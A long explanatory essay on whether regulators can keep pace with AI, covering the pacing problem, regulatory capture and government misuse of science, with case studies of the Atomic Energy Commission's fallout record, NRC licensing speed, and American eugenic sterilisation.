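# Can oversight institutions keep pace with AI research? The record of regulators on speed, capture and the misuse of science

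## What it means for oversight to keep pace, and why critics doubt it can

Governments rarely leave dangerous technologies entirely to the people who build them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines may go on sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Hospitals and universities run boards that vet experiments on human subjects. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have added institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models. These are all oversight institutions, bodies that check other people's research or products. Some can compel a company to act and are usually called regulators. Others can only examine and advise.

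Whether AI needs a regulator has been a live political question since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics often argue together that oversight bodies are too slow for the technology, that they end up serving the firms they oversee, and that governments have a history of abusing the science they control. These are separate claims and need different evidence. An agency that takes ten years to write a rule may still be honest, an agency controlled by a company may act very quickly on that company's behalf, and a government can misuse research through a body that no industry ever wanted.

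For any particular body, the objection comes down to how long it took to act, whose interests it served, what it did with the science, and whether the risk fell. The last question is easy to forget, but a slow agency can still leave people much safer than no agency would, and a prompt and upright one can achieve nothing.

### Lag and the pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law and institutions can follow. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while law is slowing down. In his account, legislatures gridlock, courts take years over a case, and agencies must complete a growing list of analyses before a rule can survive a lawsuit, a condition lawyers call ossification. Marchant expects obsolete rules in some areas and no meaningful rules in others.

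The Delaney Clause is a good example of an obsolete rule. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare substances that manufacturers could leave out. Later laboratory work suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt additives whose risk was trivial, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996. The agencies kept up with the science reasonably well in this case, but the statute held them back for decades, which matters when critics cite such cases against regulators.

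It helps to divide regulatory lag into stages: the time from a risk or event to official knowledge of it, then to a decision, then to a binding rule, then to enforcement. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law a little over three years later. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and legislators had to add duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had hardly considered.

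| Stage | What happened | Date | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Official knowledge, at the latest | European Parliament votes for a draft that covers the models behind chatbots | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| Decision | Parliament and member states agree on the text | December 2023 | 12 |
| Binding rule | The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
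| | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Enforcement | The Commission can fine the makers of such models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

Officials noticed the new technology within months. A critic who cites a total delay of 44 months is correct, but more than half of it came after the Act was in force, because legislators wanted to give companies and the Commission time to prepare. A shorter grace period would have reduced the delay a lot, but faster experts would have made little difference.

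AI kept advancing in the meantime. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a mid-2023 Brookings commentary, illustrated the problem of speed with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. By December, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A rule drafted in early 2025 around what agents could then do would have been based on tasks that take a person under ten minutes.

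Such speed defeats a rule only if the rule depends on the thing that is changing, as some rules do. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to laws and proposals that identify the most capable models, usually called frontier models, by their measurable traits. Many of those thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main training run, so they would have missed systems that were plainly at the frontier. Ball suggests regulating the company instead, because a company goes out of date more slowly than a model does. Any legislature could draft its rules this way.

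### The Collingridge dilemma

A faster legislature would still face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows what they are and can change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". His example is the car. Engineers could easily have altered its design in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the harm from lead in petrol. Decades later everybody knew about both, but whole economies had grown up around the car as it was.

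Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem. If slow law were the only problem, faster lawmaking would solve it. Collingridge argued that regulators who act early know too little about a technology's effects, so speed alone leads to mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI as the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

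Collingridge's own solution was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy finds this less helpful than it sounds, because making decisions easy to correct costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy thinks the choice is not so stark, because most technologies are somewhere between the extremes of total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, as the car was in 1908, but people could forecast its effects far better.

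Experience since 1980 supports Croy on this. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but much less disabling than its starkest statements suggest. A new machine often does harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel, emitting known pollutants or leaving known wastes, and regulators can understand those harms without understanding the machine. Regulators still tend to fall behind at first, as when governments start to clean up dirty cars only after millions are on the road, but they do catch up. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, and Parson attributes the fall to tighter controls.

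Parson counts lagging and then catching up as success only if the damage in between is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. He also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including the risk from capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". That description fits general-purpose AI well. Some of AI's harms, such as fraud, happen in familiar ways, and the encouraging record on pollution should carry over to them. We can probably learn little from it about capabilities that nobody has seen before.

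Experts in Europe lean towards pessimism. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked a panel whether AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps, and 81% called that likely or very likely. The figure has been cited more widely than it deserves. About 22 of the 203 people invited answered that first questionnaire, in mid-2024, and only two of the respondents worked in industry. The figure also reflects their expectations and does not measure whether regulation actually lags. One respondent noted that the AI Act took years to draft and that many still thought it rushed and premature, which illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. Another rejected the idea that law has to catch up with technology, arguing that regulation sets out what a society expects and new technologies have to align with it.

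### Capture

The idea that regulators come to serve the regulated owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has, by its own actions, shifted regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Stigler went further in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* and treated capture as the normal case, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

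Stigler's argument starts from the government's power to compel, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. He explains why voters in a democracy put up with this using the example of American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 each in a country of about 200 million people. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, and nobody can vote on oil quotas alone. The refiners, however, gain enough from the quotas to justify a permanent office in Washington. A politician who turns down ten industries therefore makes ten determined and well-funded enemies, while most of the people he has saved a few dollars each will never hear about it.

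Stigler's best evidence comes from the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less. These limits benefited an older rival of the regulated industry. That falls outside the usual definition of capture, but it is the pattern that most worries some opponents of an AI agency.

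Stigler's theory of regulation identifies a strong and permanent pressure on regulators, but it does not show that industry always gets its way. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article that made it famous. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, mainly citing its line about regulation "acquired by the industry." Some of Stigler's own results support this criticism. When he tried to explain when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he said the results were not robust. Proving capture in a given case requires evidence that the industry influenced the rule, since a firm may like a rule that serves everybody.

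Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists less visible channels: companies know more than their overseers, staff move between the two, and firms help to decide which questions reach the agenda. In AI the knowledge gap is wide, because the developers have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. OpenAI has itself asked for regulation. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Nine days later he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Brookings inferred that licences would burden newcomers more than companies that already hold one. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, doubts that this is the main danger, because technology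 firms have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

Stigler's account complicates the objection, because the procedure that makes an agency slow also makes it less profitable to capture. He counts official procedure, with its hearings, reviews and delays, among the limits on what an industry can extract from regulation. A study he cites found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review. Anyone who wants a much faster regulator should say which safeguards they would remove.

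### Misuse of science

Official bodies have misused science in several ways. They have suppressed or distorted findings. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed nuclear weapons and vouched for their safety, played down the danger of fallout from its tests in Nevada. They have used science to justify coercion, as when about thirty American states authorised the sterilisation of people whom officials classed as hereditarily unfit. They have also used it for hidden purposes. In 2006 the US government published a cryptographic standard containing a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted, and cryptographers came to believe that the agency could predict its output. A related abuse, which involves no science, is using a safety power for another purpose, for example by holding up a licence because the applicant has criticised the government.

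The least dramatic kind of misuse of science, and probably the most common, is presenting a policy choice as if it were a scientific result. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, calls this the "science charade". Her example is the setting of safe limits for poisons. Scientists can give mice large doses of formaldehyde and count the nasal tumours. They cannot observe what small doses do to people, and even in mice, detecting small effects would take millions of animals. So someone has to choose how to project from high doses to low ones, how to scale from mouse to human, and whether to count benign tumours. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for such questions, which can be asked of science but which science cannot answer. A single standard involves dozens of them, and each answer is partly a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

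Wagner complains that agencies hide those judgements. When the EPA set goals for contaminants in drinking water, its final rules cited only studies and calculations. Where data were thin, it applied a single "uncertainty factor", anywhere from 1 to 1,000, without explaining how this affected the final number. Raising the factor from 100 to 1,000 makes the limit ten times stricter. Some officials hide their judgements without noticing and others do it on purpose. The incentives all favour hiding them, because a decision that looks scientific is harder for courts, Congress and the public to attack. Wagner's article also impressed people on the other side of these disputes. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003), by a lawyer for the American chemical industry, called it one of the most significant articles of its decade on environmental regulation.

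The charade also slows agencies down. If a standard has to look as if it came from science, any gap in the science becomes a reason to wait or to sue. By Wagner's count, agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that science-based laws required by 1987. Laws that based standards only on what the best available equipment could achieve produced about three times as many final standards in the same time. She would require agencies to state where the science stops and let courts check that they have done so honestly. AI rules will need the same discipline, because a test score cannot determine how much danger is acceptable.

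A recent dispute shows how hard the charge is to settle once politics is involved. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a climate report by five researchers chosen by the energy secretary, Chris Wright, all of them known for questioning mainstream assessments. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide seems to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The same day, the EPA drew on the report in proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Critics said the report had been produced to support a policy already chosen. Wright said he had picked the researchers for their rigour and honesty, had no control over their conclusions, and wanted an open debate, for which the department invited public comment. In September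 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own review to inform the EPA's decision. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

The Academies have far more scientific authority than five hand-picked authors. The two also differ on Wagner's test. Whether cutting emissions is worth the cost depends on values and economics as well as physics, yet the department's authors answered that question in a document presented as a review of climate science. The Academies kept to the narrower question of whether the emissions do harm.

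### Replace the regulator, repair it, or slow the technology

Ball is the most doubtful about government, and his case rests more on incentives than on incompetence. AI threatens the livelihoods of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, who make up some of the strongest lobbies in the United States. A single AI regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where all of them could ask for rules that hold AI back. As an example, he cites a Nevada bill under which a licensed professional must review AI output that competes with that profession's work. Stigler described the same pattern with railways and trucks.

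Ball also raises practical objections. Government agencies adopt new technology late, and it is hard to see how anyone could oversee advanced AI without using it. Congress underfunds agencies even when both parties support their mission. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money. Companies may also be unwilling to share sensitive information with a body that could use it against them. Ball gives ground on hiring, the most common complaint, because the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts recruited capable people. Instead of a central regulator, he wants government to license competing private bodies to certify developers, who would receive protection from some lawsuits in exchange. His funding argument is a weaker objection to government oversight, though, because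 Congress could choose to fund the agencies properly.

Defenders of agencies attribute lag to powers, staff and design, all of which a legislature can change. Brookings argued for a new agency centred on AI, with looser and faster methods than the detailed prescriptions of the industrial age, and rejected self-regulation because of its poor record on online privacy. The European panel of Ojanen and colleagues held similar views. In that panel, 84% rated enough resources for enforcement as important for keeping the AI Act up to date, well above the share for drafting measures such as a technology-neutral definition of AI, and 80% disagreed with relying on industry to regulate itself. Again, these are the opinions of about twenty people, most of them officials, academics or think-tank staff.

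The stronger support comes from Parson's account of nuclear power and civil aviation. Both are complex and can fail catastrophically, and experts cannot fully calculate their risks, yet both have had good safety records in recent decades. He credits redundant safeguards, a small number of competent operators, and a public fear of disaster that kept everyone careful. Frontier AI also has few operators, but it does not yet have redundant safeguards or public fear of disaster to anything like the same degree, and its designs change much faster than a reactor's.

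A third group would leave the institutions roughly as they are and slow the technology. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far beyond human ability and systems showing listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover systems already in use. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a milder proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.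 The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival developer, offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Slowing AI, if it worked, would give oversight institutions more time at each stage where they lag, but the slowdown itself would face the same pacing problem. A statutory pause would have to pass Congress, which took 38 years to amend the Delaney Clause, and the Sanders and Casar bill had not passed by early December 2026. An agreement among companies could take effect much sooner, but it would need an outside body with the power to check compliance, and the companies would have to give that body access.

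## The Atomic Energy Commission and the science of fallout

Critics who distrust powerful oversight bodies often point to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which for 28 years oversaw a technology it was also building. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and on 1 January 1947 its five civilian commissioners took over the wartime bomb project. The law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the AEC both to help that industry grow and to license the reactors and protect the public from them. Meanwhile the commission went on designing and exploding bombs, and paid for much of the American research on what radiation does to the body.

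The conflict showed early. In 1956 the AEC's own panel of outside experts doubted that there was enough evidence to approve a new type of reactor near Detroit. The commission kept the panel's letter from the public and granted the construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, permanent and requiring it to publish its reports. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though nobody nearby came to harm. (The US government's AI testing centre has a milder form of this double role, because it sits in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.)

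### The sheep deaths and the Bulloch lawsuit

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven devices at its Nevada test site. Two of them, code-named Nancy and Harry, dropped most of the fallout that landed on nearby grazing land. In *Bulloch v. United States*, the ranchers' lawsuit, Judge Christensen (1982) wrote that 11,710 sheep were grazing there at the time, and that 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer.

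Government veterinarians began investigating on 5 June. The carcasses were already gone, so they examined a few survivors that one of the owners had picked out. Robert Veenstra, an army veterinarian, and Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that radiation had contributed to the deaths. The AEC then commissioned laboratory work, and in October it brought the investigators together at Los Alamos. Gordon Dunning, an AEC official, drafted a statement that most of the evidence was against fallout as a cause. Those present signed it, but the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015) reports that strong dissent remained among the veterinarians from outside the AEC.

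The AEC published its final report in January 1954, clearing the tests entirely. The US Public Health Service, which was also running the Tuskegee syphilis study at the time, agreed. Utah's health department read the report but did not endorse it. The commission, which was the agency with the most to lose from a different answer, had reached a formal finding seven months after the first field visit, which is quick for any agency.

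The ranchers sued in 1955. Christensen ruled the next year that the government had been negligent, because the AEC had not warned the herders or tried to find out where the sheep were. But the government's experts told him unanimously that radiation could not have killed the animals, and the ranchers lost. Congress reopened the matter in 1979. A House subcommittee concluded that fallout had more likely than not killed the sheep and that the AEC had disregarded evidence of this. In September 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* called these findings "a shocking breach of faith."

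The ranchers went back to court, and in 1982 Christensen set aside his own judgment, finding that government representatives had deceived him. His clearest example was the government's reply when the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with the AEC's report. Its lawyers said they knew of nobody who "now disagrees", but Veenstra said he had never changed his mind. Christensen also found that an army veterinarian working on the AEC's case had pressed the doubters to change their views, and that government witnesses and lawyers had kept quiet about a study of foetal lambs at the AEC's Hanford site that supported the ranchers. He found that some AEC staff wanted to discourage lawsuits because a court might interrupt the tests, but he found no central conspiracy and no motive of personal gain.

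The appeals court reversed Christensen twice, first in a three-judge panel opinion by Seth (1983), *Bulloch v. United States*, and then in the full court by five votes to two. Writing again for the majority, Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, held that the ranchers had the veterinarians' reports, the fallout maps and references to the published Hanford data before the first trial, and had chosen not to use them. He pointed out that the sheep given radioactive material at Hanford developed damaged thyroid glands, while the Utah ewes did not. He read "fraud on the court" to mean corrupting the court itself, not false statements between the parties. He also held that the record supported none of Christensen's findings.

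Anyone who cites the sheep case as proven fraud is therefore relying on a judgment that a higher court threw out. No court retried the question of what killed the animals, and later estimates of their radiation dose conflict. But the wording of the lawyers' answer is undisputed, and it shows that they avoided the question they were asked.

### Iodine in milk

The evidence about children is firmer. Nuclear explosions release iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. The iodine settles on pasture, cows eat it and pass it into their milk, and the thyroid of anyone who drinks the milk absorbs it. An infant's thyroid weighs about two grams, so a small amount of iodine-131 gives it a large dose.

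Harold Knapp, a scientist in the AEC's fallout studies branch, estimated the thyroid dose infants could receive from milk contaminated by fallout. *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (Knapp, 1963) compared milk samples from the summer of 1962 with readings of gamma radiation above the ground, which field monitors had been collecting for years. For every milliroentgen per hour on the gamma meter a day after the explosion, the milk reached 25,000 to 100,000 micromicrocuries of iodine-131 per litre. An infant who drank a litre of that milk a day would receive 3.6 to 18 rads to the thyroid. The federal guideline at the time was about 1.5 rads a year.

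With that ratio, Knapp could use old gamma readings to estimate doses that nobody had measured. For infants in St George, Utah, after the Harry shot of 1953, he calculated 76 to 380 rads. He also estimated that a child's thyroid could receive 50 to 250 times more radiation from the milk than from the gamma rays, so a low gamma reading did not mean that a child was safe. Milk monitoring was still poor in 1962. After one test, official monitors recorded at most 9,000 micromicrocuries per litre near Salt Lake City, but Knapp found evidence of 200,000 or more. He recommended listing every family cow within 150 miles of the test site.

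The AEC's safety division objected to Knapp's next, longer paper. Dunning, by then the division's deputy director, prepared the comments, and his superior endorsed all of them in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (Woodruff, 1963). Knapp (1963), who had moved to a defence research institute, replied point by point, and a special committee reviewed the paper. The AEC then published it, so "suppression" is too strong a word for how the agency treated this internal critic.

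Knapp's warning still came ten years too late to protect the children exposed to fallout in 1953. The AEC's monitors had largely overlooked iodine-131 in the early tests, even though scientists at Hanford had been feeding it to sheep since about 1950 to study its effects. If the two groups had shared what they knew, officials could have told parents in May 1953 to use powdered milk for a few weeks.

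Measuring the damage took even longer. In *Surgically Treated Thyroid Disease Among Young People in Utah, 1943-1962*, Weiss, Olsen and colleagues saw a possible rise in thyroid surgery among people in their twenties but could not say whether it was real. In 1983 Congress ordered a national study, which the National Cancer Institute delivered in 1997. The institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers (range 11,300 to 212,000) over the lifetimes of Americans alive at the time. Most thyroid cancers are curable. The institute's director had to explain the findings to senators that October, at a hearing published as *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950–60* (U.S. Senate, 1997).

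### Gofman and Tamplin

The committee that reviewed Knapp's paper included John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist whom the AEC had chosen to lead a new biomedical programme at its Livermore laboratory in California. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed some 400,000 American infants. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin checked the claim and estimated at most about 4,000 deaths. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but pressed Tamplin to publish it without his own estimate, which he refused to do.

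That autumn Gofman and Tamplin argued that if the whole population received the maximum dose that federal rules allowed, about 16,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year, a figure they later doubled. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level. Over the next few years Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost the funding for his cancer research and left the laboratory. The AEC denied retaliating against them, and research budgets were shrinking elsewhere too, so the motive is hard to prove.

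A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the question in 1972 and estimated the toll at 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. This was well below Gofman and Tamplin's later figure, but the committee agreed that the limit was needlessly high. By then the AEC had proposed much tighter limits on what reactors could release. The AEC's treatment of the two men looks bad, but their dissent probably made people safer.

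### Secrecy and compensation

The best evidence of misuse comes from the AEC's own files. President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to examine them, and its *ACHRE Report* appeared in 1995. The committee found that in 1947 the AEC had decided to keep wartime radiation experiments on people secret, citing the effect on public opinion and the risk of lawsuits, while telling the public that it limited secrecy to national security. In the 1950s, researchers who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout used a cover story. According to the committee's notes, insurance staff also reviewed medical papers before release. In 1948 one reviewer worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

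Defenders of the AEC point to the weapons race. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, war broke out in Korea the next year, and the Nevada site let the AEC test quickly and away from the fighting. Christensen accepted this context, and the presidential committee agreed that some of the secrecy was warranted. The committee also found that after about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects. The weapons race can justify keeping bomb designs secret, but it does not explain why an insurance office vetted medical papers or why nobody warned the herders, since the tests themselves were public knowledge.

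People who lived downwind fared no better in court than the ranchers. In 1984 a federal judge found the government liable for several cancers, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields the government's policy decisions from such suits. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, 37 years after the Harry shot. The Act included an apology and $50,000 for people from listed counties who had developed certain cancers. Congress let the programme lapse in 2024 and revived it in 2025 with larger payments.

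### The 1974 split

By the early 1970s few in Congress still defended the AEC's double role. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and the weapons programme.

The split helped in some ways. The NRC built no reactors, so it had little to lose by closing one, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. But many of the same people kept doing the same work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the AEC's old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced how the NRC regulated.

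Separation removed the regulator's own stake in nuclear power, but industry pressure survived. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision.

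It also left out the weapons sites. The Department of Energy continued to make bombs and, for the most part, to judge the safety of its own plants, so the part of the AEC that had produced the fallout scandal kept its conflict of interest.

### Is the NRC too slow?

The usual complaint against the NRC today is the opposite, that its reviews take too long and cost too much. NuScale, an Oregon company, applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020, but did not write the approval into its regulations until January 2023. NuScale said that preparing the application had taken more than $500 million and two million hours of work.

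Roughly 41 months of that went on engineering questions and another 29 on paperwork that did not make reactors safer. The paperwork is easier to cut. But speed would not have saved the first project. NuScale's customer, a group of small utilities based in Utah, cancelled its order in November 2023 after the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half.

Safety rules only partly explain why reactors cost so much. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, broke down American construction costs over several decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because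 of safety regulation. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed. But rules can also create soft costs, for instance when a late change in requirements forces engineers to redesign a half-built plant.

The NRC's defenders cite its safety record. Radiation from an American commercial reactor is not known to have killed any member of the public, and the Three Mile Island accident gave people nearby an average dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray. Parson attributes much of that record to redundant safeguards, which the NRC enforces. Slow licensing causes deaths, though they are harder to count. When a utility cannot build a reactor, it often burns coal or gas instead, and some people die from the pollution.

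### Speed and independence since 2024

Congress acted on the complaint in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and gave it until November 2026 to overhaul its rules.

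The NRC missed the second deadline. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said final rules would keep appearing through much of 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). One proposal alone ran to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The first major change to reactor rules under Trump's order became final only in October 2026, 17 months after he signed it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Rules must go through proposals and public comment even when a president wants them quickly. A week later the NRC set time limits on contested hearings, in which opponents can challenge a licence. These hearings often took years, but will now have 18, 12 or six months depending on how complex the case is (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026).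 They will also run alongside the technical review instead of after it.

Licensing had become faster before any of this took effect. The NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor on 29 May 2025, six days after the order and 22 months after accepting the application. It finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting that application. Nieh said in September 2026 that the agency was getting closer to its target but would take longer on a case if safety required it.

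The NRC's independence has suffered more visibly. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in a report quoted by Murphy that the president's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because it must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this and said the commission still makes its own decisions. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

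The October rule brings back another part of the old arrangement by letting developers support a licence application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and Defense, which want those reactors built. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the NRC that this could bypass civilian oversight, especially where the data are classified. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that the NRC said it would still review every application independently, and that it added wording saying safety standards had not changed. Independent review depends on staff who can find faults in someone else's data. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows", and the White House has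 proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) noted. The AEC had withheld a warning by the same panel in 1956. The faster reviews of 2025 suggest that the NRC could have met most of the demand for speed while leaving the panel and the commissioners alone. It will not be clear whether the newer shortcuts reduced safety until reactors licensed under them have run for some years.

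## Sterilisation boards, the Tuskegee study and the review boards that followed

The Atomic Energy Commission had weapons tests to protect when it played down fallout, but the state officials who ordered Americans sterilised in the same decades had no product to defend. They acted on a theory of heredity that prominent biologists had taught, and continued to do so long after most biologists had given it up.

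### Sterilisation by committee

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, had wide scientific backing in America before the First World War. In 1910 the biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Its field workers drew up family trees in which epilepsy, poverty and "feeble-mindedness" seemed to be inherited like flower colour in peas. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office, wrote a model sterilisation law for states to copy.

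Virginia passed a version in 1924. The head of a state institution could ask its board to sterilise an inmate whom he judged to be hereditarily insane or feeble-minded. The inmate was entitled to notice, a guardian and a hearing, and could appeal to the courts. To test the law, the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded chose Carrie Buck, who was 18. Her mother already lived there, and witnesses said that Buck's baby, then under a year old, did not seem normal. Laughlin testified in writing without having met any of them.

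In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise Carrie Buck, with one justice dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer, who barely defended her, was a former director of the colony that sought to sterilise her, and that her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Even a judge who believed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary should have rejected the order, because nobody had established that Buck or her child was feeble-minded.

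Some geneticists already disputed the theory, though few did so loudly. Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies founded much of modern genetics, left a eugenics committee in 1915. Ten years later he argued in print that nobody had separated the effects of heredity on the mind from those of upbringing.

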